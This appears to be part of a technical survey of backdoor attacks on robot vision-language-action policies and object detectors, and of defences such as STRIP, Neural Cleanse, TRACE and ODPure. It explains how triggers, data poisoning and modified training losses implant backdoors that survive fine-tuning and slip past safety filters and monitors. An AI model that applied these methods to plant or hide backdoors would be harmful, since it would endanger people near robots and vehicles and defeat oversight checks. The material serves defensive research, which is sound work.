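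The controller also limits what an attacker can do, since it may cut short or reject a motion that exceeds the arm's limits, or stop the arm. Suppose the arm's hand is limited to 1 metre per second and the policy sends it a new position 30 times a second. Each position can be at most about 3.3 centimetres from the last. An attacker who wants the hand 30 centimetres off course needs at least nine consecutive false positions, and more if the hand has to speed up and slow down gradually. An emergency stop would still disrupt production, but it would also give the owner a reason to investigate.

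Xu, Shang and colleagues, in *SilentDrift*, turn the way many policies issue commands to the attacker's advantage. From a single image the policy plans a block of movements, and the arm completes the whole block before the policy responds to a new image. Each movement is relative to the arm's current position, so errors accumulate. If each of eight movements goes 2 millimetres too far to the left, the hand ends up 16 millimetres off before the policy can correct it. To avoid a visible jerk, the attack spreads the error along a curve called Smootherstep,

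$$s(u)=6u^5-15u^4+10u^3,$$

where $u$ runs from 0 at the start of the change to 1 at its end. The curve's slope and curvature are zero at both ends, so the added motion begins and ends without a sudden change in speed.

These limits protect people from some attacks. If the controller reliably caps contact force, a backdoored policy cannot make the arm press harder than the cap allows. But a safety monitor that checks only these limits would miss a dropped workpiece or a battery inserted the wrong way round, which Zhang and colleagues give as examples of failures that stay within every physical limit.

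### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

Attacks on VLA models differ in the access they need and in how precisely the attacker controls the result. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks and adds a new one, BackdoorVLA. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger. Most of the simulated results below come from LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks.

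| Attack | Access needed | Aim | Trigger | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The training process | Any failure | Coloured block, mug or stick | 96–98% in simulation |
| DropVLA | Part of the fine-tuning data | Gripper opens at once | Red mark in a corner of the image | 99–100% in simulation; 20% on a real arm for an earlier version |
| BackdoorVLA | Part of the fine-tuning data | A long sequence of chosen actions | An object and a phrase together | 58% in simulation; 50% on a real arm |
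| State Backdoor | Part of the fine-tuning data, and the arm itself | Any failure | Starting pose | Over 90% on real tasks |

BadVLA's attacker changes the training loss. The first stage trains the part of the model that turns an image $x$ into features $g(x)$. If $g_0$ is the same part of the original model and $T(x)$ is the image with the trigger, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(x_i)-g_0(x_i)\rVert^2\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(T(x_i))-g(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

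The left-hand average keeps the features of clean images where they were. The minus sign makes training increase the right-hand average, which pushes the features of triggered images away, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. In the second stage, the attacker freezes this part of the model and trains the rest on clean demonstrations, so the rest never learns to handle the displaced features. When the trigger appears, the arm starts out normally, then drifts off course and fails in a way the attacker doesn't choose.

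*BadVLA* also tested models without the backdoor on the same trigger objects, a control that many robot studies lack. These models still completed at least 93% of the LIBERO tasks, so the objects themselves did little harm. The backdoor survived further fine-tuning on clean demonstrations of other tasks, with an ASR between 71% and 100%. The study's ASR falls when the model performs worse without the trigger, which explains the 71%. In that case, the fine-tuned model completed only 70% of the tasks without the trigger and, by the study's formula, none with it. Because the backdoor persists through fine-tuning, the attack is plausible for someone who supplies a pretrained model, as well as for someone who runs the victim's training.

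DropVLA needs much less access. Its attacker poisons 0.31% of the demonstrations, or one or two out of 432, and the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance. The near-perfect score comes from an easy case, though, because a program drew the trigger in the same corner of every image and training left out the usual random changes to the images. When Xu and colleagues moved the trigger to positions absent from the poisoned data, the success rate dropped sharply. The attacker also has to make the trigger appear while the arm is holding something, which requires control of the camera feed or someone at the scene.

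BackdoorVLA has the most demanding aim, which is to make the arm carry out a different task from the one in the instruction when the trigger appears. The attacker does this by replacing whole demonstrations. In simulation, the target motions came from the benchmark's own demonstrations, so an arm can perform them, but the model may already have learned them for another purpose. Teaching it a motion that appears nowhere in the clean data could be harder.

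The trigger in the main test combines an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. The user is unlikely to type that word, so the attacker must be able to alter instructions as well as place the object. In simulation, the average attack success rate was 67% with the word alone, 46% with the object alone, and 58% with both. The attack is therefore weakest when the attacker can only place an object. For one model on one group of tasks, the object alone worked in 5% of cases and the word alone in all of them.

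*DropVLA* found the reverse, that image triggers were reliable and text triggers were unstable. The amount of poisoned data may explain the difference, because BackdoorVLA's 4% poisoning rate gives a model about thirteen times as many examples of the trigger phrase as DropVLA's rate does. The attacks also have different goals. Swapping one task for another changes what the instruction means, so a trigger in the instruction may suit that goal better.

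In State Backdoor, the attacker is a maintenance technician who triggers the failure by slightly shifting the arm's six joints before a task, without using the cameras or any words. A search program tries many small shifts on a substitute model and keeps those that implant the failure effectively, preserve ordinary performance and stay below a chosen size. Because lighting and viewpoint don't affect joint angles, this trigger is more dependable than an object. Guo and colleagues report an ASR of over 90% for five models and five real tasks with an SO101 arm.

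They defend the assumption by pointing out that technicians routinely reset joints, and that an object trigger in a closed factory would also need an insider's help. Someone with that access could do harm directly, as a malicious integrator could, but a backdoor offers deniability. To judge the 90%, readers would also want to know how a policy without the backdoor performs from the same starting poses, because policies can fail from positions that were rare in their training data.

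Other attacks aim for something between causing any failure and forcing a fixed motion. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, describes GoBA, in which a physical box redirects the robot to a goal the attacker chooses. In *TrapVLA*, the trigger phrase is present throughout the task, but the motion changes only briefly, so that the failure looks plausible. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues designed a backdoor for models such as π0, which generate smooth, continuous motion. They say attacks on models that choose from a fixed list of movements can't be applied directly to models like π0.

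### What the success rates count

An ASR of 90% can mean different things in these studies because they define success differently. Zhang and colleagues count runs that end in the planned failure. *DropVLA* counts a success when the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds. *BadVLA* compares the backdoored model with a clean model given the same trigger, then lowers the score if ordinary performance has dropped. *AttackVLA* uses three separate measures for runs in which the robot fails in any way, stays still, or performs the attacker's sequence.

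Counting any failure as a successful attack causes the most trouble, because robots also fail when nobody attacks them. *AttackVLA* reports success rates of 39% and 44% for two adversarial attacks on an unpoisoned model, SpatialVLA. In the same paper, backdoored versions of SpatialVLA failed at about 40% of their ordinary tasks with no trigger in view. If the unpoisoned model fails as often without an attack, the two adversarial attacks achieved nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may come from the model itself and call for more refined measures.

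The trials on a real Franka arm have the same problem. A printed adversarial patch made the arm fail in 42.5% of trials, but the model with BackdoorVLA failed 40% of the time on ordinary tasks. An attacker who wants any kind of failure might not need a backdoor if a printed patch is enough, but these results don't show whether it is.

BackdoorVLA's 50% on that arm is lower but more convincing, because the arm had to put a piece of fried chicken on a plate or in a bin when the user had asked for something else, which it is unlikely to do by accident. It completed its ordinary task in 60% of trials, so the robot's limited skill probably explains much of the shortfall. TabVLA, the earlier version of DropVLA, scored 20% there on the measure for arms that stay still. That measure doesn't fit the attack and may understate it, because the published pictures show the arm lifting the chicken and dropping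 it halfway.

Attacks tested both in simulation and on real arms score lower on the real arms. TrojanRobot's best average fell from 90% in simulation to 56% on a real arm, but the two tests also used different tasks and control programs, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the real arm alone. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials on a real arm, which shows that such attacks can be reliable when the camera is fixed, the task is repetitive and the ordinary policy works well, conditions that are more common in factory cells than in kitchens.

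All the physical tasks are short, mostly picking up an object and putting it down, and none of the reported success rates measures harm to a person. Few of the results have been checked independently. *AttackVLA* confirmed BadVLA's near-100% failure rate on three models, but only in simulation. It also tested TabVLA physically, but all six *DropVLA* authors were on the *AttackVLA* team.

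## Defence tests on classifiers and detectors

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, the finished model, or the images the model receives in use. A company that trains its own classifier can check all three. A company that downloads a finished model has no training data to check, and one that sends its images to an online service can test only those images and the service's output.

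The standard defences for classifiers date from 2018 and 2019. Each assumes something about what the attacker has done, and these assumptions fit detectors poorly.

### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering, a filter from 2018, assumes that a network uses different features to recognise poisoned images than it uses for clean images with the same label. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the features just before the final classification. An algorithm then splits the images under each label into two groups by these features.

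Suppose 1,000 images have the label "speed limit" and 100 of them show stop signs with a yellow note. The network recognises the 900 real speed-limit signs by their shape and digits, and the other 100 by the note, so the images fall into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, the defender treats it as suspicious, removes its images and retrains the network. In the original tests on handwritten digits, the filter found nearly all the poisoned images.

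An attacker can avoid leaving a small, distinct group by poisoning images near the boundary between two classes, as He and colleagues do. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* re-tested clean-label attacks with half of the target class poisoned, so the poisoned and clean groups would have been similar in size. The filter also cannot help someone who receives a finished model without its training data.

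### Searching a classifier for its trigger

A defender who has the model but not its training data can use trigger inversion, which means searching for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for every class in turn. For a class $t$, it looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets where, and how strongly, the pattern covers the image. With $n$ clean images $x$ and the classifier $f$, the search minimises

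$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is small when the covered images all receive the label $t$. The second term is small when the mask covers little of the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes the classifier label any image as $t$.

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) says the method assumes that, in a backdoored model, reaching the target class takes a much smaller change than reaching any other. A patch similar to the attacker's trigger is enough for the target class, whereas a clean model needs a fairly large patch for every class.

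A model might have ten classes whose masks measure 22, 88, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 112 pixels. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 9.6. The 22-pixel mask is 77 pixels below the median, or 8 times 9.6. Neural Cleanse treats any ratio above 2 as an outlier, so the defender would conclude that this class is the target of a backdoor. The method correctly flagged the backdoored classifiers in its original tests.

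Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class and needs one class to stand out. In the shift-by-one attack by Gu and colleagues, all ten digits are target classes, so none should stand out. The search also assumes that the trigger is a small patch that works on every image. WaNet violates this assumption by warping the whole image, and ISSBA by using a different pattern for each image.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains that more than one pattern may activate a backdoor. A defender who finds one pattern and trains the model to ignore it may therefore leave others working.

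The 2024 survey also describes periodically recalculating a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model file, which takes much less work. This check shows whether somebody has replaced the file since the first hash, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was already there.

### Blending each picture during use

A defender who can see only a model's inputs and outputs can use STRIP, published by Gao, Xu and colleagues in 2019. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) lists it among defences that work while the model is running. When a picture arrives, the defender makes perhaps 100 copies, blends each with a different clean picture and classifies them all.

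Blending a photograph of a cat with one of a truck usually makes the classifier unsure. If the cat picture contains a trigger, the classifier may stay confident in the target class whatever the defender blends in. STRIP measures this with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives class $c$. If one class gets 97% and three others get 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If four classes get 25% each, it is 2 bits. The defender averages the entropy over all the blended copies and rejects the picture if the average is unusually low. In the original tests on three sets of small images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images at a setting that wrongly rejected 1% of clean ones.

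STRIP therefore works only if the trigger is strong enough to survive blending and leads to the same class on any image. A faint trigger may not survive. Blending a picture equally with a clean one would reduce a trigger's strength from 0.2 to 0.1, and the noise pattern of Chen and colleagues usually failed at 0.1. Most blended copies would then no longer set off the backdoor, so STRIP would probably not flag the picture.

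*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* showed in 2025 that early tests of defences used more poison than the attacks needed, which made the backdoors easier to detect. However, one existing defence consistently detects *3S-Attack*, a newer attack.

### Why these methods fit detectors badly

The training-data filter sorts images by label, so it would not examine people whose labels an attacker has deleted to make the detector miss them. It would not examine the trigger in the clean-label disappearance attack by Cheng and colleagues either, because that trigger lies in the unlabelled background. A filter that examined each annotated box might still catch an object generation attack, because that attack adds boxes labelled "person" that contain only a trigger.

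Trigger inversion requires a much larger search on a detector than on a classifier. A classifier with 80 classes needs 80 searches. If a backdoor in a detector with 80 classes turns objects of one unknown class into another, the defender must consider 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs, and must also search for where on the object to put the pattern. For the attack by Luo and colleagues, which hides objects of any class, the defender would have to search for a pattern that turns objects into background. Chan and colleagues add that many trigger inversion methods assume one simple network, whereas a detector has several parts.

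Chan and colleagues also reject pruning, which removes neurons that are seldom active on clean images. Pruning is resource-intensive and can lower a detector's mAP. To check its effect, they say, the defender would need triggered images and an idea of the attacker's goal.

Chan and colleagues adapted two classifier defences to Faster R-CNN on the VOC dataset. One, the one-pixel signature, describes a model by how its output changes when single pixels are altered. It correctly identified 17 of 30 models as clean or backdoored, barely better than guessing.

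*BadDet* also tested STRIP, averaging the entropy over all the boxes in a picture and setting the threshold so that 5% of clean pictures would raise a false alarm. This version missed at least 30% of the triggered pictures for each of the paper's four attacks.

Averaging over boxes probably explains part of this. If nine ordinary objects each have an entropy of 0.55 and a falsely detected person has 0.05, the average is 0.50, which looks normal. A person the detector misses has no box, so they add no low value to the average.

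### Detector Cleanse

Chan and colleagues then designed Detector Cleanse, a defence that tests each predicted box separately. It blends the area inside the box with 100 clean object features in turn and averages the entropy of the resulting predictions. If a trigger has created or relabelled the object, the detector should keep predicting the target class with unusually low entropy. If a trigger is hiding a person, it cancels the features that would normally make "person" by far the most probable class, so the probabilities are more even and the entropy is unusually high.

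The defender therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit on average entropy. Chan and colleagues centred the normal range at 0.51 and tried different thresholds for the distance from that centre. With a threshold of 0.3, they treated an image as poisoned if any box had an average entropy below 0.21 or above 0.81.

The test used 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures. At the chosen threshold, the defence's accuracy was 91.0% for object generation, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification. The defence missed some misclassification triggers because the detector reported the false class with low confidence. It missed disappearance triggers when they failed to lower the detector's confidence that a person was present, in which case the attack itself may have failed.

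The reported error rates are harder to interpret because they don't match the paper's definitions. The paper defines misses as a share of triggered pictures and false alarms as a share of clean ones. For object generation, it reports 4.1% misses, 4.9% false alarms and 91.0% accuracy, but under those definitions the accuracy should have been about 95.5%. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, as they do for the other attacks and thresholds with complete figures. This is consistent with counting both kinds of error as shares of all 1,000 pictures. In that case, Detector Cleanse missed 8.2% of the triggered pictures and rejected 9.8% of the clean ones.

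Even a false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a camera that records 30 pictures a second, because the defence would reject more than one clean picture every second. Crowded scenes should produce more false alarms, since the defence rejects a picture if even one box looks odd. If each box had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a picture with 12 boxes would have about a 22% chance of being rejected. Widening the range reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. For object generation, moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 lowered the reported false alarms from 9.8% to 2.4% and raised the misses from 2.7% to 6.3%.

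The defence may also be less useful for hidden objects than its score suggests, because a successful attack leaves their boxes with very low confidence. If an online service returns only confident boxes, its customer would have no box to test where a hidden person is standing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, object that Detector Cleanse requires full knowledge of the attack. That seems too strong, because the user can estimate the normal entropy range from clean features alone, even those from another dataset. However, the two entropy limits are based on the expected effects of four known attacks, and a different attack might not push the entropy outside them.

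### Trigger inversion for detectors

A defender who has the detector's weights can search for its trigger despite the larger search space. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that older trigger-inversion methods struggle partly because they assume a trigger affects every test example equally. In a detector, a trigger may flip some boxes easily and hardly affect others. Averaging over all the boxes can hide the search's progress on the ones that flip easily, so Django gives more weight to boxes that prove more vulnerable during the search.

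Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models, covering three datasets, three detector designs and two types of attack. It was up to 38% more accurate than six earlier methods, though the typical gain must be smaller, and had about a tenth of the computing overhead. Because the tests included only two types of attack, they can't cover object generation, misclassification and disappearance separately.

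ODSCAN, a 2024 method by several of the same researchers, reduces the number of possibilities the search must consider. *ODPure* lists all three of these goals within its scope.

Inversion requires access to the detector's weights, so it suits a company that can examine a detector before installing it, but not a customer of an online service. A detector that fails the test still has to be repaired or replaced.

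### Comparing the two stages of a detector

One method for repairing a detector uses the two stages of Faster R-CNN and similar designs, where the first proposes regions and the second classifies them. Zhang and Liang (2024) argue in *Towards Robust Object Detection* that a backdoor usually affects mainly one stage. When the trigger appears, the first stage may still give a high score to a region containing a person while the second classifies that region as background.

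For each proposed region, they compare the scores from the two parts, ignore small differences and average the rest. They used the attack by Luo and colleagues on four two-stage detectors.

| Detector | Average disagreement, clean | Average disagreement, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

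A threshold of 0.58 separates all the models, but only narrowly, since the highest value for a clean model is 0.55 and the lowest for a backdoored one is 0.61. The bigger problem is that the detection procedure takes triggered images as input, although Zhang and Liang otherwise describe a defender who has only a small set of clean images. A defender who already has triggered images knows, or can easily work out, what the trigger looks like.

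To remove the backdoor, the defence resets the part of the detector with the strongest disagreement to random weights, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images. On triggered images, this raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 8.8% to 28.5%, compared with 14.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The reported improvement of about 90% over fine-tuning is evidently the relative gain from 14.9% to 28.5%, not the share of the backdoor removed.

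The repair also reduced performance on clean images by more than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and Liang put the loss at less than 4%, but Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell 5.2 points, from 33.7% to 28.5%, and the other three detectors lost between 6.6 and 7.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning caused similar losses, so much of the drop probably came from training on a small dataset.

The scores after repair are also odd, because each of the four detectors has exactly the same mAP and five other scores on triggered images as on clean ones. Luo and colleagues found that a patch on every object slightly lowers the mAP even of a detector without a backdoor, so exact equality in all 24 comparisons is hard to explain by successful repair alone and may be a reporting error.

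The tests cover only disappearance attacks and measure their effect by mAP, which Dunnett and colleagues showed to be a poor measure of how many objects vanish. The method can't be applied directly to detectors such as YOLO, which have no separate stage for proposing regions.

### Changing the background

TRACE, a defence by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, needs only the detector's output and some publicly available pictures, not the model's weights or training data. It is based on the observation that a detector's confidence normally depends partly on an object's surroundings. For example, a detector is more confident about a car on a road than about one in the sky. But its confidence in a false person created by a trigger hardly depends on the scene.

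TRACE blends a faint background into the picture many times and records how the confidence of each detected object changes. If $c_i$ is the confidence of object $i$, $b$ a background from a set $B$ and $\alpha$ the strength of the blend, the score for a picture $x$ is

$$V(x)=\min_i\,\operatorname{Var}_{b\in B}\Big[c_i\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha b\big)\Big].$$

The test uses the minimum because a single trigger is enough to make an image dangerous. In a demonstration with 50 backgrounds and a strength of 0.15, the variance for a trigger that creates a person was 0.008, well below the values for ordinary objects.

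Some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, also have stable scores. Stop signs all have the same shape and colour, so a detector recognises them almost anywhere. TRACE compares each suspiciously stable object with reference pictures of the class the detector assigned it, and ignores the object if it looks similar enough. A square that the detector labels as a person looks nothing like the reference pictures of people, so TRACE still treats it as suspicious.

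This test can't reveal an object that has disappeared, because a missing object has no confidence to measure, so TRACE also adds small pictures of other objects to the scene. A trigger that hides a person tends to suppress detections in the area around it, which makes the results for the added objects vary more than they would in a clean picture. TRACE flags a picture if the confidence for its existing objects changes too little against new backgrounds or if the results for the added objects vary too much.

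Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TRACE against seven attacks on three datasets. They report that it improves AU-ROC by 30% over existing defences and resists attackers who know about it. AU-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered picture gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. It is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how many triggers the defence would miss at a false-alarm rate a truck operator could tolerate.

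TRACE is also slow, because the detector has to run an extra time for each of the 50 backgrounds. For a camera that records 30 pictures a second, that is 1,500 extra runs a second. When TRACE correctly flags a picture, the operator learns that something is wrong but not where the hidden person is. A truck could respond by stopping, but an attacker who wants it to stop could then just show it the trigger.

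### Cleaning the picture

*ODPure* is an input sanitisation method meant to restore the correct detections so that the system can continue to operate. Like TRACE, it needs only the detector's output.

The defence first makes 45 damaged copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. An image-restoration model then repairs each copy. Because this model has learned what ordinary photographs look like, it can usually rebuild a blurred person, but it should have more trouble rebuilding an arbitrary trigger pattern. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies, and an algorithm groups boxes of the same class that lie in nearly the same place. The defence keeps groups of about ten or more boxes and reports the box with the highest confidence score from each.

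The defence therefore recovers a hidden person who reappears in at least roughly ten of the 45 copies, and removes a false person who remains in about nine or fewer. Lowering the required number would recover more hidden people but let through more false ones.

TRACE relies on triggers being unusually stable and *ODPure* on their being fragile, but these assumptions are compatible because the two defences disturb the picture in different ways. Blending in a background at a strength of 0.15 leaves a patch clearly visible, whereas blur can destroy the fine pattern of a chessboard. In *ODPure*'s tests, a moderate blur alone cut the ASR of a disappearance attack on YOLO from nearly 100% to 34.5%, but changing the contrast hardly affected it.

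The next table gives the range of ASRs for YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the VOC and COCO datasets. The first two columns of results are for a chessboard trigger, and the last two are for triggers chosen to defeat the defence.

| Goal | Chessboard, no defence | Chessboard, with ODPure | Poké Ball, with ODPure | White square, with ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 87.7–94.6% | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
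| Disappearance | 69.3–99.9% | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| Generation | 65.1–99.8% | 0.0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

Against the chessboard trigger, ODPure stopped every generation attack and most misclassification attacks, but about a fifth to a quarter of the disappearance attacks still worked. It did not reduce the detector's ordinary performance much. A purification method designed for classifiers lowered the ASR of a misclassification attack on COCO to 2.8%, about as low as ODPure did, but the detector's mAP was 30.6%, compared with 52.0% with ODPure.

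The white square is much harder to remove because it has no fine detail for blur and noise to destroy, and the restoration model may treat it as part of the scene. The largest reduction in ASR that *ODPure* reports for this trigger is 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%, and the reductions for misclassification are between 22% and 36%. These results don't support its claim of a reduction of over 60% even for the white square.

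This is a serious weakness because plain patches are easy to print and common in attacks. Luo and colleagues used a white patch, and Dunnett and colleagues used a blue square. The Poké Ball is meant to represent a real object, but it was inserted digitally, so the results don't show how well the defence works on a trigger in front of a camera.

*ODPure* takes about 15 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, and restoration accounts for almost all of that time. Without restoration, the ASR of the disappearance attack on COCO rose from 25.4% to 94.5%. A warehouse truck moving at one metre per second would travel 15 metres before the first cleaned picture was ready. The paper suggests using faster restoration models on vehicles. For now, the method is better suited to checking recordings or cleaning a dataset before training.

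### Goals that the tests leave out

A defence can do well against the attacks it was tested on and still leave a detector vulnerable. The table compares the detector defences whose tests are described above.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Goals tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse, from Chan and colleagues | Scores for each box and some clean object features | Generation, regional and global misclassification, disappearance of one class | Disappearance of any class |
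| Django, from Shen and colleagues | The model's weights and some clean images | Two types of attack | At least one of the three main goals |
| Comparison of stages, from Zhang and Liang | The weights, clean images and, for detection, triggered ones | Disappearance of any class | Generation, misclassification and one-stage detectors |
| TRACE, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The detector's output and public images | Attacks that add, remove or relabel objects | Recovering the correct detections |
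| *ODPure* | The detector's output and a restoration model | Generation, misclassification, disappearance of one class | Disappearance of any class, and plain triggers |

Defences work best against object generation attacks, perhaps for the same reason that these attacks are the easiest to carry out. The false object depends entirely on the trigger, so destroying or isolating the trigger removes the object too. To undo a disappearance attack, a defence must also recover the real object, which may no longer be clear in an image damaged enough to disable the trigger.

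### BadDet+ against fine-tuning and compression

Dunnett and colleagues tested their attack, BadDet+, against two defences that work on any type of detector. One was fine-tuning on clean images, and the other was FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after small changes to them. They used detectors trained on the Mapillary traffic signs and gave the defender 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training data. They repeated each test ten times with different images.

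Before fine-tuning, BadDet+ hid nearly all the signs with triggers in fixed positions. After fine-tuning, even with 100 images, the disappearance ASR was still above 40% in most cases. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor considerably but did not make the detector safe. For misclassification, the original BadDet attack generally survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. The defences largely neutralised only BadDet on FCOS, and only with FT-SAM.

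Truong and colleagues had much better results with fine-tuning on classifiers in 2020, although one network, NasNet, still had an ASR of almost 20% for a black square. It is unclear from these results whether backdoors in detectors are harder to remove, because the defenders had very different amounts of data. Truong and colleagues set aside 19% of each dataset as clean images, about 800 flower photographs or 9,500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks also differed, since BadDet+ changes the training loss and theirs only poisoned the data. A fair comparison would give the owner of a detector several hundred clean images, which many companies could collect.

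Dunnett and colleagues also tested JPEG compression on FCOS and DINO at several quality settings. The compression discards fine detail from a picture before the detector processes it. No setting greatly reduced the ASR without a large loss of mAP. The best setting against misclassification was a quality of 25 out of 100, at which the detector still reported the false class for more than 60% of the triggered signs and the real class for fewer than 45%.

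*BadDet+* does not test pruning or run-time defences such as TRACE, and *ODPure* uses attacks modelled on the original BadDet. Nobody appears to have tested BadDet+ against defences designed for detectors. The BadDet+ trigger is a plain blue square, so the white-square results suggest that ODPure would have trouble with it.

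## Defence tests on robots

An industrial arm's limits on position, speed and force don't stop every harmful motion, since the arm can drop a workpiece without exceeding any of them. A robot can also run a safety filter, which overrides the learned policy when its next motion would take the arm outside a predefined safe region. Zhang and colleagues, who studied backdoors on FANUC and xArm arms, argue that a backdoored policy can get past this filter too, because the filter checks whether a motion is physically acceptable, not whether it does the right job.

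### Motions that stay within every limit

Suppose an arm has to put black screws in the right-hand container, and a backdoor makes it put one in the left-hand container. In both cases the arm carries the same screw at the same speed and ends above a container. To catch the mistake, a filter would need information about which screw belongs where, and only the learned policy contains that information.

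Some monitors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when an image or the policy's internal features look unusual. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that these monitors may miss a trigger that is an ordinary workshop object.

They did not test physical-limit checks or learned monitors as separate defences, so their claims about both rest mainly on reasoning. The claim about physical limits has some indirect support, since industrial arms enforce such limits themselves and the attack still succeeded in 36 of 40 runs. The claim about learned monitors is weaker, because other researchers detected many triggers in 2026 by monitoring a policy's internal features.

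### Covering the trigger on an industrial arm

Zhang and colleagues' defence edits the camera image before the policy receives it. It uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image belong to the task, such as the screws and containers. In the rest of the image, it looks for regions that have a high weight in the policy's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the image influences the output. For example, a roll of tape at the edge of the table should have little influence on how the arm sorts screws, so the defence covers the tape if its weight is high.

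Zhang and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the policy on clean data, using the screw-sorting task with the trigger in view. The percentages in the table apparently give the amount of clean data.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2% | 4 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Fine-tuning, 4% | 4 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Fine-tuning, 8% | 3 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
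| Covering suspicious regions | 1 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

Five runs support only a rough conclusion. The difference in task success is very probably real, because if both defences restored the task equally well, chance would produce a split of 0 to 5 in favour of covering only once in 252 tries. The drop in successful attacks from 4 to 1 is less certain, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 50%.

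The two counts for covering add up to six, although there were only five runs. At least one run must have counted both as a successful attack and as a completed task, unless the counts come from separate runs. Perhaps the arm dropped a screw and then picked it up again, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the overlap. After fine-tuning with 8%, two runs ended in neither the planned failure nor a completed task. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged the policy, and runs without the trigger could have shown whether it did.

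The defence had little effect on the arm's speed. On a desktop graphics card, the arm completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer suited to robots, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown negligible, but a factory would notice a 9% loss of output if it were real. Each number comes from one ten-minute window, so the difference may be chance.

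An attacker who knows about this defence could put the trigger on a screw or on the arm itself, because the defence never covers anything that belongs to the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but say the moving arm often hides such a trigger, which can make the attack less reliable. Their argument is most convincing for a failure late in the motion, such as a drop during the lift, when the gripper already covers part of the screw. It is less convincing if the attack takes effect before the arm reaches the object. In the SEMBA trials, for example, the printed square was on the cube that the arm gripped and was in full view when the model chose the grip. Zhang and colleagues suggest using depth measurements to look for odd patches on objects' surfaces, but they have not tested this.

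Fine-tuning works better against some robot backdoors than others. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted backdoors in pretrained VLA models and then fine-tuned them on clean data. After fine-tuning, the *BadVLA* attack averaged an ASR of 36.6% on real-robot tasks, while their own attack, INFUSE, averaged 79.8%. INFUSE changes only the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely alters, such as the part that processes images. The weights there changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the part that outputs actions.

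In simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that BadVLA's attack success rate averaged 31.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 71% to 100% in the original *BadVLA* tests. The higher rates therefore seem to depend on how the victim fine-tunes the model.

### Rebuilding the suspicious part of the picture

Bera, which Li and colleagues describe in *When Attention Betrays*, also cleans the image and leaves the policy unchanged. It relies on a pattern they found inside backdoored VLA models. A VLA model divides an image into small patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token, which passes through many layers. In the early layers, a backdoored model spreads its attention over a triggered image much as it does over a clean one, but in the later layers its attention shifts from the object the robot should handle to the trigger.

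Bera first looks for unusual tokens. The defender takes about a fifth of the robot's successful clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their tokens. For each token $b_j$ in a new image, Bera then calculates

$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu),$$

which measures how far the token lies from the clean ones, allowing for how much those normally vary. If a token were a single number with a clean mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 2.5 would score 1 and a value of 4 would score 16. Bera marks every token above a threshold.

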